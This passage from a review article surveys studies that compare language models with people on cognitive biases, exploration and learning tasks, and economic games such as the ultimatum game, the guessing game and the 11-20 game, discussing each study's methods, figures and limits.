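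More detailed instructions did not work better. On the three prospect-theory questions, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but it brought no improvement. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the simple instruction, this made normative answers 29 points less common and human-like answers 20 points more common. Describing human errors apparently made the models more likely to reproduce them.

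Bini and colleagues offer an untested conjecture for each of the two opposite trends. Stronger models may have more human-like preferences because their post-training relies more on human feedback, in which people rate replies and training rewards the kind they favour. These models' beliefs may be more accurate because more data and computing power help them identify statistical regularities.

All twelve models had been trained on human feedback, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 biases and concluded that they originate in the first stage of training and that later training modifies them. Two of the 32 became more apparent after the later training. If that conclusion is right, human feedback could strengthen or weaken a preference but would not usually be its source.

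### Testing many biases at once

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. They chose the biases from 188 candidates, ranked by how often management publications mention them. For each bias, they wrote a control version of the test and a version with a trigger for the bias, and GPT-4o filled in details from 200 workplace scenarios. In the anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The triggered version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The researchers tested 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them.

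In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The triggers moved answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts meant to reduce the bias backfired slightly, making the models 4.4 percentage points less likely to match the control answer. Bini and colleagues' longer instructions had also backfired.

The largest of these studies is Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*. They collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to 220 scenarios, each with 25 variations and five levels of detail. The scenarios covered eight biases:

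- anchoring
- availability
- confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what one already believes
- framing
- interpretation bias, giving an ambiguous event a good or bad meaning
- overattribution, blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain
- prospect theory, which here meant avoiding a possible loss
- representativeness, judging by resemblance to a stereotype

Averaged over the eight, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Models did worst on representativeness. Asked which of two people was a photographer, for example, Gemma 2 9B picked the one with tattoos and baggy clothes, though "either" was an option.

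These percentages show how often models gave the one answer to each scenario that Knipper and colleagues had labelled as biased. A model that guessed at random would also score well above zero, so the percentages are not equivalent to a shift between two conditions. The label is also sometimes doubtful. Their prospect theory example offers 100 coins for certain, or an 80% chance of gaining 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble averages 150 coins, so they count the sure 100 as biased, but a cautious person can take it without violating expected utility theory. A single choice like this cannot show an inconsistency the way the lottery pair can.

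### Why results on anchoring conflict

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the normative answer to Bini and colleagues' anchoring question in every run, while Llama 3 70B always gave the human-like one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) contrasts two other studies that disagree about whether stronger models are less prone to anchoring. Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor or reason step by step.

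Confidence may explain part of the conflict. Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman found that confident models can be unaffected by an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Arithmetic alone would produce some of this difference. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of the anchored answer by 2.7 in two models. If the first model gives that answer a probability of 40% without the anchor, it gives 64% with it. If the second gives it 1% without the anchor, it gives less than 3% with it, and a researcher who looks only at its final answers will see no anchoring.

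Confidence also depends on training, so anchoring might come from post-training. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared two base models with their post-trained versions. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice items with nine numerical options. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained a low number, a high number or, in the control version, a string of X's. The researchers used the model's probability for each option to calculate its average answer, then expressed the shift from the control as a share of the range of options.

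| Model | Shift after a low anchor | Shift after a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11% | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | −14% | +20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −4% | +4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | −6% | +2% |

For a question whose options ran from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 20% would be about seven days. Both base models showed anchoring, so post-training was not needed to produce it. Post-training increased the effect of both anchors in Qwen but had mixed results in Llama. These results fit the view that biases begin in the first stage of training, although two small model families are limited evidence for it.

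A second explanation is that a model may have reason to treat the number as information. A slot machine reveals nothing about the answer, but a manager who asks whether to spend more than 87% might be giving a hint. Jhang therefore presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. An index compared the resulting estimates:

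index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For example, if the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 110 and 90 then give an index of about 0.25. A similar index devised by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman averaged about 0.5 in people, though they chose the anchors differently.

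With random anchors, Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates nearly copied the anchors. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. But a pilot had shown that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many of the answers for a fair test. A low index on facts a model has learned is weak evidence of how anchors would affect its estimates when it has to guess.

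The form of the answer affected anchoring in opposite directions in two models. Jhang also asked each model for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) asked six models to find grammatical errors in 123 short passages. The prompt stated as a fact that the passage contained a certain number of errors, which was either two more or two fewer than the true number. The stated numbers therefore differed by four between the two versions of the prompt. The counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 3.3 to 3.7, while those reported by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by at most 0.2.

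In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated that there were six, it listed six, but the five it added were not errors. Yang notes that the design cannot separate anchoring from following instructions, since a model told that there are exactly six errors may list six to comply. The low Gemini figures also do not prove that those models ignored irrelevant information, because the models reported too few errors under every prompt.

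### Preferences and beliefs in later models

The later studies only partly support Bini and colleagues' distinction. For beliefs, all the models Jhang tested came close to the correct answer on base-rate problems, including Qwen3-8B, which had nearly copied random anchors. Bini and colleagues place both base rates and anchoring in their belief group, but a base-rate problem contains every number needed to calculate the answer, while answering an anchoring question usually requires a fact that the model may not have.

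The trend towards human-like answers does not hold consistently for preferences. In Knipper and colleagues' prospect-theory scenarios, answers labelled as biased fell from 59% in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 34% in the 32-billion-parameter version, and were at 37% in the 72-billion-parameter one. Larger models were thus mostly less human-like, whereas Bini and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference, because calculation settles some preference questions but not others. In the coin example, the gamble has the higher average, so a model that calculates averages will choose it. In the lottery pair, both options have the same average, so a model can calculate correctly and still choose inconsistently.

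Another test of preference looks for status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already in place. Jhang reports that models preferred change on average in a study by Malberg and colleagues, but preferred the status quo in experiments by John Horton and colleagues. Jhang asked models which of two everyday options was better for someone, after labelling one at random as the current arrangement or the default, and found no confirmed effect of either label. However, the prompts made clear that the labels were random, and the models were judging another person's interests instead of making a choice.

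Gain-loss framing still changes newer models' advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical treatment, investments, careers and legal claims, and asked seven models whether to go ahead. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success (such as 60%), and another gave the chance of not succeeding (40%). The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

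The answer changed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. At least nine in ten changes went from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned failure. The two versions describe one course of action more or less favourably, and people also tend to judge an option more harshly when its description stresses failure. This effect differs from the one in the lottery pair, where talk of losses makes people more willing to gamble. Zhang and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so their results cannot show whether the models are more or less sensitive to the wording than people.

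GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, at 63%, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, at 22%. GPT-5, at 33%, changed its answer slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, at 29%, so greater capability did not reliably reduce the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, the effect persisted when the prompts were reworded as ordinary conversation, and answers differed much more between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same one. Expressing the probability in a single standard form reduced the rate of changed answers in that follow-up from 34% to 7%.

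## Do models learn and explore over many trials as people do?

A vignette gives participants all the information at once, but in many other experiments they learn what an option is worth only by choosing it, so each choice affects what they know when they make the next. The simplest such task is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The participant chooses repeatedly among several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and sees only the payout of the chosen machine. Exploitation means picking the machine with the best record so far, and exploration means trying another to learn more. A participant who only exploits may never discover a better machine, but constant exploration wastes turns on poor ones.

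### Exploration, planning and risk

People explore in two ways. In directed exploration, they choose an option because they know little about it. In random exploration, their choices become noisier, so they sometimes take the option that looks worse. The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, separates the two. Each game has two slot machines and begins with four draws that the experimenter dictates. The participant then gets either one free choice or six. New information can improve later choices only in the six-choice games, so the one-choice games are the control.

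Researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games. In some games, three of the dictated draws are from one machine and one is from the other. Picking the less familiar machine more often in long games indicates directed exploration. In other games, two draws are from each machine, so the machines are equally familiar. In these games, picking the machine with the lower average more often when the game is long indicates random exploration.

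In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found both effects in data from 1,392 people and trained neural networks to predict the choices. The networks were right about 81% of the time in short games but only 73% in long ones, and a gap remained even when the networks were given the participant's identity. Some human exploration therefore seems to be truly random, so a language model that behaved like people would also have to be hard to predict.

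The two-step task, published by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in 2011, separates habit from planning. In a version for language models, a traveller boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. Each ship reaches its own planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, the traveller trades with an alien and receives either treasure or junk. Suppose the first two days go like this:

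| Day | Ship | Planet reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | junk |
| 2 | X | Y | treasure |

A traveller who acts from habit repeats the last rewarded choice and so boards ship X again on day 3. A traveller who plans notices that the treasure came from planet Y. If a visit to planet Y is worth *v* and a visit to planet X is worth nothing, ship Y is worth 0.7*v* and ship X only 0.3*v*, so the planner switches to ship Y. After a trip to the expected planet, both strategies lead to the same choice, so only trips to the unexpected planet can distinguish them. Psychologists call the habitual strategy "model-free" and the planning strategy "model-based", where "model" means a mental map of the task. People use a mixture of both. The two strategies earn the same amount of treasure on average, so a participant's earnings can't show which one they used.

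In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, participants pump up a series of balloons. Each pump adds a point, and they can cash in at any time, but if the balloon bursts, they lose its points. Suppose the chance of bursting is 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on. A balloon then survives *n* pumps with probability 1 − *n*/128, so planning to pump *n* times earns *n*(1 − *n*/128) points on average. This average is highest at 64 pumps, but most people stop well before that. Researchers usually measure risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

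### CogBench

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, combined these three tasks with four others and took ten behavioural measures from them.

| Experiment | What the participant does | Behavioural measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | estimates which urn a ball came from | weight given to the initial odds; weight given to the ball's colour |
| Horizon task | chooses between two machines | directed exploration; random exploration |
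| Restless bandit | chooses between machines that swap payout rates, and states a confidence | how well confidence tracks accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | learns about four pairs of machines at once | learning rate; optimism bias |
| Two-step task | chooses a ship, then an alien | planning |
| Temporal discounting | chooses between sooner and later sums | preference for sooner money |
| Balloon task | pumps or cashes in | risk-taking |

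The learning rate is the fraction of each surprise (the gap between the actual and expected reward) that a participant adds to the next estimate. If a participant expects 10 from a machine, receives 20 and now expects 13, the learning rate is 0.3. Optimism bias means a higher learning rate after good surprises than after bad ones.

The 35 models, all from 2023 or earlier, included GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, and PaLM 2, but about two thirds were versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 1 matched or beat people's scores on five of the six tasks that had a score. But none of the seven best-known models resembled people on most of the behavioural measures. Nearly all of them outscored people on the horizon task while exploring less. On the balloon task, models tended either to take no risk or to keep pumping until the balloon burst. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score with opposite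 strategies. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted pumps on all balloons, not just unburst ones, because models that never cash in have no unburst balloons to average.

They then tested which features of the models predicted the results. Larger models scored higher and planned more in the two-step task, whereas the amount of training data and extra training on computer code made no clear difference. Models trained on human feedback had behavioural profiles 11.7% closer to the average person's. Binz, Akata and colleagues later found that post-training made models less like people, but they measured the probability that models gave to people's responses. The CogBench estimates are uncertain because several developers had not published the size or training of their models.

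Later models also scored well while behaving differently from people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw cards from four decks, two of which pay more per card but lose money in the long run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a reworded version to 120 people and to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All five models outscored people. By the last ten draws, people took cards from the two good decks about equally often, but every model favoured one of them. All five also chose the option with the highest estimated value more consistently than people did.

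### When do models explore at all?

In short or easy tasks, a model can do well without exploring. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on a harder bandit task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

A simple "greedy" program can settle on the wrong button. It presses each button once, then always presses the one with the best average. If the best button pays nothing on its first press and at least one other button pays, the program never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at zero and the other's always stays above zero. This happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, and other unlucky starts raised the failure rate to 48% in simulations.

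GPT-4 often failed in the same way. In more than 60% of 500-round runs with the most basic prompt, it abandoned the best button early on. Under some other prompts it made the opposite mistake and pressed all five buttons about equally often until the end. The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both failures was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a table of each button's presses and average payout in place of the raw history. With this prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of 200-round runs, compared with 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the table.

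Reasoning models explore more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, described each participant's choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing machine *k* is proportional to

exp(β[*Q* + φ*S* + ρ*R*]).

Here *Q* is the estimated payout of the machine, *S* is the uncertainty about it, and *R* is 1 if the participant chose it last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ means more directed exploration, and a high ρ means a stronger tendency to repeat the last choice. For example, suppose one machine has an estimated payout of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has an estimated payout of 8 and an uncertainty of 4. With φ = 1 and ρ = 0, their totals are 11 and 12, so the participant is more likely to choose the second machine, which is less familiar.

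With two machines and fixed payout rates, more reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's directed exploration close to the human level and o3-mini's above it. With four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, both models' directed exploration stayed well below the human level. Drift makes exploration harder to time, because a machine that was poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best.

A bandit score reflects both how well a player gathers evidence and how well they use it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated these skills with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. To measure how much poor sampling lowered success, the researchers kept each player's samples but replaced the final answer with the best inference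 from them. People succeeded in about 61% of games, against 68% for the best possible strategy, and GPT-5 mini did about as well as people.

Several models drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people or better, but in all 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model chose its samples less well than people did. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan and Xie (2025) found that most models also did worse than people in an open-ended game about combining elements to discover new ones, with the reasoning model o1 as the exception.

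### Replay and closed-loop testing

These results come mainly from closed-loop tests, in which a model's own choices determine what it sees next. The alternative is replay, in which the model predicts each choice in the record of a person's session, but the record always continues with what the person actually did. Binz, Akata and colleagues used replay with Psych-201. The developers of Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that they trained on human experimental data, also scored it this way.

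Replaying a person's choices makes the comparison fair because every model gets the same history, but it can hide errors that would compound if the model made its own choices. For example, a person might press button B, win nothing, try B again ten rounds later and discover that it is the best option. A model that stops predicting B after one failure will mispredict the second press. Once that press and its reward are in the history, the model predicts B from then on and ends the session with one error. If the same model were choosing for itself, it would never press B again and would behave unlike the person for the rest of the session.

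Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a related problem, that GPT-3.5's failure over whole games was not visible in single decisions. They gave the model the first 30 rounds of games that other players had started and asked for one choice. Under two of the prompts that had led to the failure, its choices fell within the range of those made by two successful bandit programs.

### Twenty-five interactive tasks

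In closed-loop testing, once a model has made unusual choices, there may be no person with the same history to compare it with. To address this, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, trained neural networks to serve as judges. They built MindGym, a set of 25 interactive tasks that includes the balloon task, the Iowa task, bandits and an ultimatum game. For each task, they trained a small recurrent network, which processes a session one event at a time, to predict people's next responses. On people they had not been trained on, the networks beat random guessing by an average of 38 percentage points.

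The network then scored the language models. At each step, it received the model's own history and assigned a probability to the choice the model made next. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities, which Cao and colleagues rescaled so that random choices score 0 and real people score 1 on average.

They tested three models from 2026 without extended reasoning and varied how much of the session they showed each one. The table shows the rescaled scores, averaged over the 23 tasks in which participants choose among fixed options.

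| What the model sees of earlier trials | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| the whole history | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| the last six records | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| the six records most similar to the current situation | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| summaries of earlier episodes, split at surprising events, plus recent records | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

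Memory raised the score of every model, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored as high as people when it had the whole history. On the 17 tasks with a best answer, memory also raised the share of best answers by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

A model can score 1 without behaving like a person. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that does the same gets an average score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.61. A model that always chooses A gets a better score of ln 0.7, or −0.36, but it would score very badly in replay.

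This happened in the N-back task, where participants say whether the current letter matches the one that appeared *N* letters earlier. Most letters do not match. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" 96% of the time and its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is chance, yet its rescaled score was 1.10. With the whole history, its accuracy rose to 78%, but its score fell to 0.98.

Cao and colleagues therefore split the average score into two parts:

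average score = −(entropy) − (divergence).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's choices are. Divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those the network learned from people, and is zero if they are the same. In the example, the model that copies people has an entropy of 0.61 and a divergence of 0, while the model that always chooses A has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.36.

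The calculation requires a model's probabilities, which were available for DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks. DeepSeek's score improved by 0.228 when it was given the whole history. Lower entropy, meaning more predictable choices, accounted for 0.174 of this, and lower divergence accounted for 0.054. Across both models, lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the improvement in three of the four memory designs. Divergence increased with the fourth design, which retrieved similar records. No change in divergence relative to the no-memory condition was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

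### Behaviour over whole sessions

Comparing complete sessions revealed differences that did not appear in the score. The table below gives the range across the three models and the typical result when the networks trained on human data played the tasks themselves. In the castle task, the player passes through two sets of doors to reach a treasure whose value changes. In the card task, each card the player turns over adds points until a loss card ends the round.

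| Behaviour | Networks trained on people | Models without memory | Models with the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle: repeats the previous first door | 49% | 36–48% | 67–96% |
| Iowa: switches decks between draws | 49% | 14–33% | 3–20% |
| Iowa: draws from the good decks | 51% | 53–61% | 70–91% |
| Balloons: pumps per balloon | 37 | 2.4–3.6 | 1.5–4.3 |
| Cards: cards turned per round | 5.1 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.6–0.9 |

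Memory made the models better at the Iowa task but also much more repetitive than people. With the whole history, GPT-5.6 Luna had a rescaled score of 1.25 in the castle task, well above the human average, but it chose the same first door as in the previous round 96% of the time. On the two risk tasks, all the models were far more cautious than people, with or without memory. Across nine tasks, Cao and colleagues found that 53% of the behavioural features they checked fell within the human range when models had no memory, compared with 34% when they had the whole history.

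Cao and colleagues also compared replay with closed-loop testing, using DeepSeek and Qwen on four tasks. Replay imposed histories that the networks had generated, and the models would have chosen differently on roughly half of the trials. In four of the eight combinations of task and model, the memory design that scored best in replay was not the best in the closed loop. On the Iowa task, giving DeepSeek the whole history left its replay score at −0.74 but raised its closed-loop score from −0.50 to −0.25. Repetition may explain the difference, because after a model has drawn from one deck many times in a row, the network gives a high probability to another draw from that deck, and the model looks human when it repeats its choice.

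A learned judge can show that people often make a given choice after a similar history, even if no participant had that exact history. Its probabilities are well supported where people's sessions are plentiful. When the networks played on their own, they matched people on all 14 features that Cao and colleagues could compare. After 50 rounds of the same door, however, the judge is extrapolating from the few people who did anything similar. Cao and colleagues propose, but have not done, a direct test in which people see the histories that models produced and make the next choice.

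## Do models treat other players and moral dilemmas as people do?

In the tasks so far, a participant's earnings depended on chance or fixed rules. In an economic game, they also depend on another player, so a player's choice reflects both how much they care about the other person's payoff and what they expect that person to do. The table describes three standard games.

| Game | Rules | What a purely selfish player does | Usual human play |
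|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | one player divides $100 with another, who has no say | gives nothing | some give nothing, but many share, often equally |
| Ultimatum | one player proposes a division of $100; if the other refuses, both get nothing | offers very little; accepts anything | offers are often near half, and many people refuse low ones |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate: 3 points each; both defect: 1 each; one defects alone: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | defects | a mixture of cooperation and defection |

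If a prisoner's dilemma lasts a known number of rounds, a selfish player should defect in the last one, because the other player can't reward cooperation afterward. If both players expect this, cooperating in the round before is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many people still cooperate in the early rounds.

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, gave these and other games to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with 30 sessions for each role. They compared the models with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on a classroom platform. GPT-4 always split the money equally, both as dictator and as proposer in the ultimatum game. As the responder, it was most often willing to accept $1, an offer that fewer than a fifth of people would accept. In the first of five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5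 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people.

Mei and colleagues nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 passed their test of human likeness. The test draws one action from the model and one from a random person, then compares how common each is among people. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's action was more common 45% of the time and the person's 31%; the rest were ties.

Like the MindGym score, this test favours a player who always makes the most common choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection was slightly more common than cooperation, and GPT-4 did badly because it usually cooperated. It won only when it defected and the person cooperated (0.083 × 0.451, or about 4% of the time), and lost when it cooperated and the person defected (0.917 × 0.549, or about 50%).

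To summarise what the models seemed to want, Mei and colleagues looked for the weight *b* that best explained their choices if each player maximises

*b* × (own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × (partner's payoff).

The best value of *b* was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. With the payoffs in the table and a partner who cooperates, a player with *b* = 0.5 cooperates, because cooperation is worth 3 and defection 2.5. At *b* = 0.6 the two choices are worth the same. The formula cannot explain why GPT-4 split money equally, because with *b* = 0.5 every division of $100 is worth 50. Mei and colleagues also tried a version that applies square roots to the payoffs, which makes an equal division worth 50 and giving everything to one player worth 25.

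### Repeated play

Cooperating in the first round can also benefit a selfish player who expects the partner to respond in kind, so it doesn't prove generosity. In every session where GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and its partner defected, GPT-4 defected in the second, though the models often returned to cooperation later.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-player games against one another and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination, like the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, both players earn nothing unless they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. Over many rounds, they could share the gains by taking turns. Caring about the total payoff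 isn't enough to coordinate, because both ways of matching can give the same total, so the players also need to predict each other.

Other comparisons suggest that models adjust to a partner less readily than people do. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors experiments designed for people. The models used shortcuts like those of human players but applied them more rigidly and responded more slowly when conditions changed. GPT-4's high rate of cooperation is also not typical of all models, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between developers and between model generations.

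A review of this literature, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), finds that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or to play closer to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own. Fairness concerns what a player wants, while playing close to an equilibrium usually requires reasoning about what others will do. The next two games test that reasoning.

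### The guessing game

In the guessing game, also called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to a stated fraction of the average, such as two thirds.

Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of that, which is 33. Someone who expects everybody else to pick 33 picks 22, and one more step leads to 15. Economists call these level-1, level-2 and level-3 reasoning. Repeating the steps forever leads to zero, which is the equilibrium. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, nobody chose zero and only 6% of people went below 10.

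Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game from earlier human experiments, 50 times each. The prompt described the opponents and told the model it had the same skills and knowledge as they did. The table gives the average guesses for two of Nagel's versions. The last row, calculated from the human averages, shows roughly which guess would have won against 17 such people.

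| Player | Target: half the average | Target: two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Winning guess against people | about 13 | about 24 |

Every model guessed lower than people, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated play. Llama 4 Maverick guessed closest to the equilibrium of zero in both games, but it would usually have lost because its guesses were too low against opponents who reasoned less than the equilibrium requires. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average guess when the target was half the average, and the two GPT models did when it was two thirds.

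The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. All five guessed lower against people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (the source of the bat-and-ball question) than against people who scored low. They also guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students.

With only two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so players don't need to predict each other's guesses. If the guesses are 0 and 60, for example, the average is 30 and the target is 20, which is closer to 0. Zero can therefore never lose, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. People often miss this. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose zero.

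GPT-4o classified the 500 explanations that the five models gave in the two-player games and found that none identified the dominant strategy. The models sometimes chose correctly anyway. Against a conference audience, Llama 4 Maverick's guesses averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 4.35, so nearly all of them must have been zero. A model can reach zero by assuming that the opponent will reason all the way to the equilibrium, without noticing that no other guess can do better, whatever the opponent chooses.

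*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports the opposite result for the guessing game, with models reasoning at levels 0 to 1, below people. The choice of model could explain a difference this large. When Alekseenko and colleagues gave the half-the-average game to older Llama models, the one-billion-parameter model guessed 49 on average and the 405-billion-parameter model guessed 21, compared with 27 for people.

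### The 11-20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of reasoning with the 11-20 money request game, which they chose because it was less likely to be in the models' training data. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20.

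Asking for 20 brings the largest guaranteed sum. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and receive 39. If the other is likely to ask for 19, the best request is 18, and if 18 is likely, the best request is 17. If both players ask for 11, neither can go lower and each would do better by asking for 20, so no single number is an equilibrium. People typically ask for 17, three steps down from 20.

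Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models from 2023 and 2024. The more advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly answered 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with answers spread over the whole range more widely than people's. No model's distribution of answers matched the human one.

The models also reacted differently from people when the rules changed. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, and people respond by asking for 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. Another variant makes every request below 20 equally costly, so undercutting further carries no extra risk. GPT-4 had explained its choice of 19 as a way of avoiding losses, but it did not go lower in this variant.

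Gao and colleagues suspect that models looked more strategic than people in the guessing game but less strategic in the 11-20 game because they were more familiar with the guessing game. When asked to state the rules of each game, the models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the 11-20 game. Some models also misread the rules. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes thought the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more*. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested mostly newer models, so the difference between the two studies may reflect the models as well as the games. But Gao and colleagues cite earlier guessing-game studies in which models reasoned at least as deeply as people, so the age of the models is unlikely to be the full explanation.

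After Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons that Arad and Rubinstein had published, its distribution of requests no longer differed significantly from the human one. Centaur, which was trained on many other human experiments, still did not match the human distribution. GPT-4o's success may therefore show only that it could reproduce this particular set of answers.

### Action and inaction in moral dilemmas

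Moral dilemmas have no opposing player, but they still involve deciding how much weight to give other people. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, pulls the lever, while a deontologist, who holds that some actions are wrong whatever they achieve, may refuse. Far fewer people accept the sacrifice in the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing someone into the trolley's path.

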